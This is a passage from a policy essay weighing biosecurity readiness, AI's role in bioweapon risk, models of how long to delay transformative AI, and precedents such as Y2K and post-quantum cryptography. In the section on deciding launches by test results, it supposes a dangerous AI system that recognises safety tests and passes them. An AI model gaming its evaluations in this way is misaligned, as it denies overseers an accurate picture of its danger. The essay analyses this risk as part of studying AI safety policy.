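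Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined executives of DNA companies in asking for such a law, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). British ministers were considering a similar law in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). EU member states have agreed a position on a directive that accompanies the proposed regulation (ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* (2026)), but the screening duties are in the regulation.

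About a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, where leading suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. The United States, China and the EU together have about 70% of these companies, so an 80% target would require nearly all of them, and some suppliers elsewhere, to comply with screening requirements.

### Detection: how soon anyone notices

The median delay between the start of an outbreak and its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009, according to *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan et al., 2010).

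The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks offers a more recent test. Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied it to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Health workers detected 54% of them within seven days, but only 27% met all three parts of the target. Rich countries can also be slow. American officials confirmed bird flu in dairy cattle in March 2024, and genetic evidence later suggested that the virus had been spreading in them for two to four months.

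Once an outbreak is detected, laboratories still have to sequence the pathogen to learn what it is and how it is changing. The COVID-19 pandemic expanded this ability. WHO reported that the share of countries able to sequence rose from 54% in March 2021 to 68% in January 2022.

Having a sequencing machine doesn't guarantee quick results. *Global disparities in SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance* (Brito et al., 2022) used two thresholds, sequencing at least 0.5% of cases and sharing the results within 21 days. During the first two years of the pandemic, 78% of high-income countries reached the first threshold, compared with 42% of poorer countries. Rich countries shared about 25% of their sequences within 21 days, and poorer countries about 5%. Speed was the weaker of the two measures even in rich countries, and three weeks is already a long time in a fast outbreak.

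Ordinary tests look for microbes that doctors already suspect, so they could miss an engineered pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from a city or an airliner, and can reveal unfamiliar microbes. A good indicator would be the share of people already infected when the system raises an alarm. If infections double every three days, a system that raises the alarm when one person in 10,000 has been infected gives about ten days more warning than one that does so at one in 1,000.

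Metagenomic monitoring is still mostly at the pilot stage, and even ordinary wastewater monitoring has insecure funding. In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed cutting the national US wastewater programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on detection that uses COVID-19 as a stress test of existing systems and argues for continuously ready monitoring.

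### Response: 326 days against 100

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the previous record for a new vaccine, took about four years. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of 100 days. A modelling study, *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024), estimated that meeting the target in 2020 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths, or about 11 million with added investment in manufacturing and health systems.

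No new vaccine has met the 100-day target. The nearest precedent is the 2009 influenza pandemic, when regulators approved vaccines in under five months because manufacturers only had to change the strain in an existing product. The plan is to create the same advantage for other viruses by developing and testing a prototype vaccine for each dangerous virus family in advance.

Preparing candidate vaccines in advance has already shortened the time between declaring an outbreak and starting a vaccine trial. When Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus in September 2024, health workers began giving an experimental vaccine nine days later. Uganda started a trial of an Ebola vaccine four days after declaring an outbreak in January 2025. In both cases researchers had candidate doses ready for a known virus. Both vaccines were still unauthorised, however, and an engineered virus might not resemble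 any prototype virus that researchers have prepared for.

Authorisation isn't delivery either. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 coverage, as the Institute for Progress essay notes.

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late for an outbreak that nobody slowed, so a vaccine target means little without defences that work from the first day. Starting from 100 infections and doubling every three days, an outbreak would in principle reach everyone on Earth in about 79 days, though real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect. If masks, cleaner air and distancing lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, the same outbreak would have caused only about 14,000 infections by day 100.

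### Masks and indoor air

A mask stockpile is one of the few defences that planners can compare directly with what an outbreak would require. In early 2020 the US health department estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles. The national stockpile had about 12 million, or 0.3% of that number.

By January 2022 the stockpile had grown to about 750 million respirators, which raised the score to 21. The government then gave 400 million to the public, which lowered the score to about 10. It doesn't publish a current inventory, so outsiders can't calculate today's score. Respirators also expire, typically after about five years, and those bought during the pandemic are reaching that age. A published count of usable respirators, along with the number factories could make in a month, would be a better indicator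 than the amount spent on the stockpile.

Cleaner indoor air has the advantage of working before anyone knows that there is an outbreak. A standard model for airborne infection gives each person in a room a chance of infection equal to

1 − e^(−*k*/*Q*)

where *Q* is the flow of clean air and *k* combines everything else, such as how infectious the sick person is and how long people stay. If the chance is 20%, doubling the clean air lowers it to about 11%, and six times as much lowers it to under 4%. The formula is the same for any airborne pathogen, natural or engineered.

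Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 classrooms in the Marche region of Italy and found at least 80% less COVID-19 transmission in those with strong mechanical ventilation. Only 316 classrooms had such systems, and their schools may have differed from the others in ways besides ventilation.

In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published its first standard for controlling infection through indoor air. It specifies how much clean air each occupant needs when the risk of infection is high. Compliance is voluntary unless a local building code adopts the standard. The natural indicator is the share of schools, hospitals and offices that could meet the standard within a day, but there is no national record of it.

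### Treaties and money

The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members, a support staff of about four, and no inspectors. It relies on members to declare relevant activities every year. A little over half now do so, up from less than half ten years ago. Nobody independently checks the declarations, so the increase shows only that more members are submitting them.

Governments came close to adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, but the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but they failed to agree on its proposals in time. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such an announcement stays on the lowest rungs of the ladder of coordination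 until other governments accept the system and allow it to be used for checks.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it can't take effect until countries finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and 60 countries then ratify the agreement. Under the system they are negotiating, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a share of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic.

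WHO member states had planned to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2026, but the new goal is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegates saw no reason to hurry, given what was at stake. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects warned that month about the consequences of delay.

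The United States took no part in the agreement's adoption and left WHO in January 2026. Partly because it was losing its largest donor, WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%, to $4.2 billion. In August 2025 the US health department also began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA, the technology behind the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, is among the fastest vaccine technologies to adapt to a new virus. The department argued that other kinds of vaccine were safer and protected better against respiratory viruses, but many vaccine scientists disputed this.

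In Britain, by contrast, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats. The laboratory plans to detect threats and develop vaccines, according to Moon's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It could become important, but its October launch is too recent to have changed any indicator.

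### How much AI adds to the threat

The best direct evidence about the threat comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for skills needed to produce a virus. One group could use the internet and mid-2025 AI models, and the other could use only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

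About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result counts against the claim that a chatbot could already turn any novice into a competent virologist. High scores on written biology tests had seemed to support that claim.

The trial's null result does not rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The Institute for Progress essay, whose authors' employer helped fund the trial, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks and predicts that this will probably be the last null result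 of its kind. The trial also did not measure the effect on trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they can already do the manual work.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns help with known kinds of weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that the company's tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

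Companies treat a capability threshold as reached when they can no longer confidently rule out the danger, so reaching one doesn't show what people can actually do with a model. Companies then add safeguards, and a trial of the model without them would not reflect their effect. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a whole design task.

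Repeating the novice trial every year with the same tasks, the latest models and more participants would give biosecurity the record of demand it lacks. Researchers would have to publish faster, because the first trial's results appeared six months after it ended in August 2025.

### Whether defence has gained ground

The tools have improved since 2019. More countries can sequence a virus, and vaccine makers have a technology they have used at scale. Screening customers is also becoming cheaper. The Institute for Progress essay cites a study in which an AI-assisted check of a customer cost $1.18, against $14.04 for a human reviewer, with accuracy at least as good. AI could also shorten vaccine design, although design was never the main delay. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the genome, and trials and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year.

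Those slower steps depend on institutions, most of which have weakened since 2025. A prototype vaccine saves time only if someone has already funded its early trials, and other countries can use a pathogen's genetic sequence only if the country that finds it shares it. The United States has left the organisation that coordinates this sharing and has cut work on the vaccines that are fastest to develop. American DNA screening is the main exception, though its strongest provisions are not yet in force.

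Biosecurity has therefore probably weakened relative to the threat since 2025, after improving somewhat during the pandemic. The shortest demonstrated time for a new vaccine is still 326 days, while at least one AI company no longer rules out that its models could give serious help with known weapons. The size of the decline is uncertain because the novice trial is consistent with AI having contributed little in practice so far. If AI has contributed little, most of the decline comes from decisions about budgets and membership, which governments could reverse faster than they could invent a new defence.

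## When waiting lowers total risk

Governments could use extra years before transformative AI to fund vaccines, build verification devices and hire evaluators. But an engineered outbreak or a nuclear war could happen in those years, with no advanced AI to help prevent it. Whether a delay lowers total risk depends on how fast each danger grows or shrinks during that time.

### State risk and step risk

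Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts dangers by how they relate to time. A state risk is danger that accumulates while people stay in some condition. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of asteroids, since one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, also called transition risk, is danger that people face once, when they pass from one condition to another. The usual example is the arrival of superintelligence. Bostrom compared step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Waiting at the edge reduces the danger only if people use the time to find the mines.

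He also imagined a lever that speeds up or slows down all large-scale change, such as technology and economic growth, while individual people live and think at their normal pace. At half speed, a century of change takes two centuries. People are exposed to asteroids and supervolcanoes for twice as long before they can defend against them. They meet the same dangerous inventions in the same order, but have twice as many years to prepare for each. Someone who worries mainly about state risks should speed up change, as long as a safer period lies ahead, while someone who worries mainly about step risks may want to slow it down.

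Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with AI's step risk, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book. The summary also gives a counter-argument from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, so something may stop most civilizations from spreading through space. Runaway AI is probably not the obstacle, because it would itself spread and be visible. The obstacle may therefore be some other danger that comes before superintelligence, in which case waiting is riskier than it looks. The argument is speculative, since the obstacle could also lie in the past, for example if life rarely begins.

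### Delaying AI alone

Proposals to delay AI would leave most other technology advancing at its usual speed. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), the greatest existential risks other than superintelligence come from new technologies such as synthetic biology and autonomous weapons. Aligned superintelligence would probably help people survive these risks. If only AI is delayed, people have to face more of these technologies without that help.

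On the other hand, vaccines and verification devices would also keep improving, whereas Bostrom's lever would slow them along with everything else. Bostrom himself recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that this could give researchers more time for alignment without adding to other risks. An example would be delaying AI while speeding up work on vaccines and DNA screening.

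### How long to wait

A simple model shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Let *h* be the yearly risk of a catastrophe from anything other than the AI transition. Let *p* be the risk that the transition would end in catastrophe if it happened today, and suppose that this risk falls at a rate *r* while people wait. For small values, *r* is close to the percentage by which the risk falls each year. After *T* years, the chance of having survived the wait and then coming through the transition is

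e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p* × e^(−*rT*))

The first factor shrinks with time and the second grows. Waiting helps as long as the second grows proportionally faster than the first shrinks. The two rates are equal when the remaining transition risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), and solving for *T* gives the best wait:

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*(*h* + *r*)/*h*)

If the result is negative, the transition risk is already low enough that the best wait is zero. The table uses a transition risk of 20% today. Total risk is the chance of a catastrophe during the wait or in the transition.

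| Yearly fall in transition risk (*r*) | Best wait if *h* = 0.2% | Total risk | Best wait if *h* = 1% | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 years | 1.9% | 5 years | 6.4% |
| 10% | 23 years | 6.4% | 8 years | 16.0% |
| 5% | 33 years | 10.0% | 4 years | 19.6% |
| 1% | 18 years | 19.6% | None | 20.0% |
| Negative | None | 20.0% | None | 20.0% |

Waits are longest at intermediate values of *r*. If preparation goes very quickly, people soon finish the useful part, and if it goes very slowly, waiting gains them little. With *h* at 0.2% and *r* at 1%, an 18-year delay would lower total risk by less than half a percentage point.

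If readiness is falling, *r* is negative and the formula for *T* no longer applies, because both factors shrink with time. Suppose *h* is 1% and the transition risk grows by 5% a year. Five years of waiting would then raise total risk from 20% to 29%.

Waiting too long can also be worse than not waiting. If transition risk fell by 10% a year, a government that believed *h* was 0.2% would wait 23 years. If *h* was really 1%, its total risk would be about 22%, higher than if it had gone ahead at once. Estimates of *h* vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* (2020) for existential dangers other than AI add up to about 9% over the next century, or roughly 0.1% a year. At that rate, the best wait would be about 30 years.

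### What readiness indicators would have to estimate

The transition risk in this model covers everything that could go wrong, so *r* depends on institutions as well as on alignment research. If we assume for simplicity that the risk is inversely proportional to relative readiness, *r* is the continuous growth rate of readiness minus that of AI's demands. If readiness grows 5% a year and demands grow 30%, *r* is about −21%. If demands stop growing while readiness still grows 5% a year, *r* is about 5%. A company that withholds a model but continues its research may therefore gain little from the delay, while halting the research itself could make it worthwhile to wait for the same institutions to improve.

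None of the readiness indices estimates *r*. A country's score describes its institutions at one point in time, and even a steadily rising score would not show how much less likely those institutions were to fail. Verification is an example of what an estimate would involve. If being able to verify rules about data centres would halve the transition risk, and this takes the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues estimated, *r* would average about 14% over those years. Verification would contribute nothing to *r* if nobody started the work, however long the delay lasted.

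Forecasters could estimate *r* more directly by giving the risk of catastrophe if transformative AI arrived next year and the risk if it arrived after a five-year halt. Answers of 20% and 15% would imply an *r* of about 6%. These forecasts would be hard to check, but they would address *r* itself and would not need to be precise. Waiting lowers total risk only if *r* is greater than *h* × (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is four times *h* when the transition risk *p* is 20%. If *h* is 1%, indicators would only have to establish whether *r* is above or below 4%.

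### Bostrom's case for a short pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), supports much shorter waits, mainly because it changes what counts as a loss. It considers only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view), so the background risk is each person's own death from any cause rather than human extinction. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

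In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is roughly 40. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33%.

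Those limits compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets people choose the date, his formula is almost the one above, with a yearly death rate of 2.5% (one in 40) in place of *h* and a small correction for deaths after the launch. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. He then adds one refinement after another:

- Valuing future years 3% less for each year of delay lengthens the wait to 2.6 years.
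- If life after AGI is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once.
- If each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the wait returns to 1.1 years.

The eight-month result depends heavily on the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people is only about 0.76% a year. Most people alive today are decades from death, so a constant rate of 2.5% greatly overstates how many would die during a short wait. Putting 0.76% into Bostrom's formula changes the result from eight months to about 11 years. The correct figure would be slightly lower, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. The versions that discount future years are less sensitive to the death rate.

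Bostrom's more detailed model lets the rate of safety progress vary over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research, so he expects a burst of safety progress followed by diminishing returns.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
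| 2a: first work on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d: fundamental research | Unlimited | 2% |

With these rates, the first 16 months after AGI cut the risk by almost half. At 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years. The best pause is therefore usually short and comes after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. If AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause is about nine months. For a starting risk of 50%, it is 16 months. If the people in charge could also speed up the first phase, the best policy, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 16 months in both cases.

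All this depends on the burst of progress, which is assumed rather than measured. Such a burst is plausible for alignment research but less so for readiness in general, because having an AGI in a laboratory would not by itself get a treaty ratified or monitoring equipment installed in data centres. If much of the transition risk comes from weak institutions, rushing through the first phase would take away time they need. The arrival of near-AGI could also make the pause more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons. In Bostrom's model, doubling the death rate at that point shortens the nine-month pause to under four months.

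Someone also has to be able to pause. A developer ahead of its rivals could use its lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom notes that current leads are only a few months. Longer pauses would require rivals to stop together. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, and does not recommend any particular policy based on the models alone.

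### Deciding by test results

If the launch date is fixed, decision-makers cannot use what they learn while they wait. In another version of the model, they do not know how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Bostrom calculates that the best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures.

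*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this policy with the best fixed pause. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best fixed pause is 1.3 years and leaves an average risk of 20.2% at launch. With tests, the average pause lengthens to 3.2 years and the risk drops to 17.3%. In a scenario where AGI already exists, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, but the risk at launch is slightly higher. Decision-makers are better off with tests in both cases because they can wait longer only for the systems that seem to need it.

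The policy works only if test results reflect the real danger, which is harder to assume now that models often recognise tests. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 80% or 5%. On Bostrom's assumption, passing one test lowers the chance that it is the more dangerous kind from 50% to 17%. If the more dangerous kind recognised most tests and passed four out of five, passing one would lower that chance only to 46%. Bostrom adds that tests have little value unless the people in charge are willing to base the launch decision on the results.

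### Who counts

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's paper leaving out future generations. The omission shocked him because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter greatly. Bostrom's paper also measures well-being and mostly ignores what people prefer. It does consider people's concern for living relatives and friends, and argues that old people's concern for the young roughly cancels out young people's concern for the old. But its results don't account for anyone's concern for people not yet born.

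Häggström thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he calls the paper's silence on this elitist. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to avoid responsibility, since Bostrom can answer any criticism of his conclusions by calling them mere calculations from one point of view. Häggström worries that policymakers will take the conclusions literally.

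Bostrom's replies to other critics, below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, partly confirm that prediction. He writes that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that it may be one component of a more plausible view. One commenter pointed out that any earlier generation with the same values would have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That describes how they behave but does not show that they should take such a gamble.

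To show the effect of counting future generations, the table uses the same assumptions throughout: a transition risk of 20% that falls at 10% a year, a background extinction risk of 0.2% a year, and 170,000 ordinary deaths a day among the 8.2 billion people alive now.

| Wait | Chance that humanity comes through | People alive today whom ordinary deaths have spared | Expected number who benefit |
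|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 8.2 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 10 years | 91% | 7.6 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 23 years | 94% | 6.8 billion | 6.3 billion |

Waiting ten years is the best of the three options for people alive today. Waiting 23 years is best if humanity's survival matters far more than anything else, because so many people could live afterwards. The extra 13 years raise the chance of survival by about three percentage points, but some 800 million people die of ordinary causes in that time. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on the second view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

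On both views, waiting at least ten years is better here than not waiting, because the transition risk falls quickly. If that risk were rising, going ahead immediately would be better on both views. The ethical dispute therefore matters most when preparation is working, and it mainly affects how long preparation should continue.

### Growing out of danger

Economists have a different argument against delay, which gives future generations full weight. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world in which the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a stage with a 0.5% yearly risk before better technology makes it safe. The chance of surviving that stage is about 78% if it lasts 50 years and about 88% if faster progress shortens it to 25. Faster progress may raise the risk in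 the near future by starting the dangerous stage sooner, but it also shortens it. If technology stopped advancing for good during the dangerous stage, the risk would never end and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

A temporary burst of progress helps only if the total risk over all future time is finite, which requires a safe enough period in the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think growth makes such a period more likely if governments set policy well. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same mechanism in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which growth raises the yearly risk but brings forward the time when society is rich enough to make safety a priority.

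The result can reverse if safety policy doesn't respond to the pace of technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, policy improves at a fixed pace while technology makes the world more dangerous. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive, but with faster growth policy can't keep up and catastrophe becomes certain. AI oversight looks more like this case than like well-set policy. For example, the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on dates that lawmakers had fixed in advance, regardless of how fast AI advanced.

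Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also concerns state risks, which come from living with a technology. Hurrying does not reduce the number of dangerous discoveries when the danger comes from making the discovery, as in their example of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. If the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves how long it lasts, so the total does not directly change. If doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because researchers run several dangerous experiments at once, the total doubles unless the prospect of faster growth leads governments to increase safety spending enough to prevent it.

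*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers transformative AI that speeds up growth without reducing existential risk, so that faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction. In this case, a planner should accept much more risk if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer than if it falls quickly. If it falls quickly, the planner should accept very little risk, however fast AI would make the economy grow.

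The economic argument therefore best supports speeding up general progress to get through a period of nuclear and biological danger sooner. It is much weaker as a case for speeding up AI, because at least part of AI's risk comes from the transition itself and regulators have not kept up.

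## What earlier warning time and pauses achieved

Nobody has measured how quickly people would reduce the danger from transformative AI during a delay, but some earlier episodes give hints. Governments and companies had years of warning about two large computing problems. In 2023, campaigners asked AI developers for a six-month pause and listed what the developers should do during it. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models to repair its safeguards.

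### The Year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900 when the year 2000 began. A program might then calculate that a pensioner born in 1930 was minus 30 years old. The deadline for fixing this was certain, and nobody could postpone it. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about the problem in 1971, and a 1993 article in *Computerworld* brought it to wide attention.

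The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, put the Year 2000 computer problem on its list of high-risk areas in February 1997. GAO also published a guide that instructed agencies to list their critical systems, plan the conversion, and set aside enough resources for testing. From May 1997, agencies also had to report every quarter how many of their critical systems could handle the year 2000.

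| Date | Critical US federal systems reported ready | Full months left |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | 31 |
| May 1998 | 40% | 19 |
| End of March 1999 | 92% | 9 |
| Mid-May 1999 | 93% | 7 |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | 0 |

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* called the progress up to May 1998 slow. The share of critical systems that were ready had risen 19 percentage points in a year, and at that rate it would have reached only about 70% by the deadline. GAO had already warned that agencies would not fix every critical system in time at their current pace. The share then rose 52 points in ten months, more than three times the earlier rate. GAO reported that the government missed its goal of 100% by March 1999, but it still had nine months to deal with the remaining 8%. Agencies supplied these figures themselves and could improve them by reclassifying systems as not critical.

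Few Year 2000 computer failures affected the public, according to GAO's early 2000 testimony, *Leadership and Partnerships Result in Limited Rollover Disruptions*. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) gives much of the credit to steady pressure from Congress, regular reporting, and cooperation between agencies, states, companies and other countries. GAO had taken part in the campaign it was judging, having issued more than 160 reports and testimonies on the subject.

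The US Department of Commerce estimated that American governments and businesses would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K problem. People still dispute whether they needed to, because Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less and also had few failures. Defenders of the spending answer that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and received fixes that American software makers had already written. Both points are plausible, so comparing countries does little to settle the dispute.

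Comparing organisations within one country is more informative. By September 1999 only 28% of American schools had their critical systems ready, yet few had serious trouble in January 2000. The economist John Quiggin used this example in 2005 to argue that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. But some failures were hard to notice or undo. In Sheffield, England, a computer that miscalculated mothers' ages gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Early repair was probably worthwhile where a failure could do lasting harm, and wasteful in many other places. The compliance figures can't show how much harm the repairs prevented, since nobody left a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired for comparison.

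### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Websites, banks and software updates rely on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets and check who signed a message. It is secure only as long as certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the problems that most of these systems relied on. Nobody knew when such a computer would exist.

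In December 2016 NIST, the American standards agency, asked for replacements for the public-key cryptography that quantum computers could break. It accepted 69 candidates, let cryptographers around the world attack them, and published the first three standards in August 2024, 92 months after the call. Much of that time was useful because it exposed weak candidates. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour. Both schemes had survived years of study, so if NIST had hurried, it might have standardized one of them.

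Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, measures how much of it uses the new encryption. The share rose from about 2% in early 2024 to 13% at the end of that year. By late October 2025, it was more than half of the traffic from people rather than bots. Most of the rise came from a few companies changing default settings in browsers and servers. Google switched the new encryption on in Chrome in spring 2024, before the standards were final and more than ten years before the US government's 2035 target for completing most of its own move.

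Digital signatures have been slower to change than encryption. In late 2025 hardly any websites could prove their identity with a post-quantum signature, partly because the new signatures are much larger and can slow connections. It also made sense to change encryption first, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, whereas forging a signature requires breaking the system while people still rely on it.

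The threat then came closer in a way few had planned for. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public, but both moved their own switch to the new standards up to the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Adoption figures are too recent to show whether those operators have done so.

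Preparing for quantum computers thus turned out to help against AI that is good at mathematics. The companies report that their discoveries do not affect the new standards. If NIST had started only in December 2026 and taken as long as before, the first replacements would have arrived in August 2034. It was partly luck that the preparation helped, because the new standards could have had the same weakness. On 30 November, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on some lattice problems, and two of the three standards are based on lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break those two standards, but the group expects the attack to improve.

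The ten years led to a tested replacement and protection for much of everyday browsing, but not to a finished migration. The companies and agencies that moved their dates forward in December could presumably have done so sooner.

### The six months requested in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

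The letter also listed what developers and governments should do. They have now had 44 months to do it, more than seven times as long as the letter requested.

| What the letter asked for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts | Partly. Each company has its own policy, and joint practices are voluntary |
| Research redirected towards making existing systems safer | No. Companies do more safety research but still train stronger models |
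| Capable regulators dedicated to AI | Partly. The EU has one with powers to enforce rules |
| Tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power | Partly. Developers must notify the EU of the largest models, but nobody tracks all the chips |
| Watermarks and records of origin | Partly. China has required labels on AI-made content since September 2025 |
| Auditing and certification | Partly. Two companies have invited evaluators in, and no general certificate exists |
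| Liability for harm caused by AI | Partly. New EU product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026, but the EU dropped a separate law on AI liability |
| Robust public funding for safety research | Partly. Britain spends £66 million a year on its institute, and the United States far less on its own |
| Well-resourced institutions to handle economic and political disruption | Mostly no. Governments rely on existing agencies |

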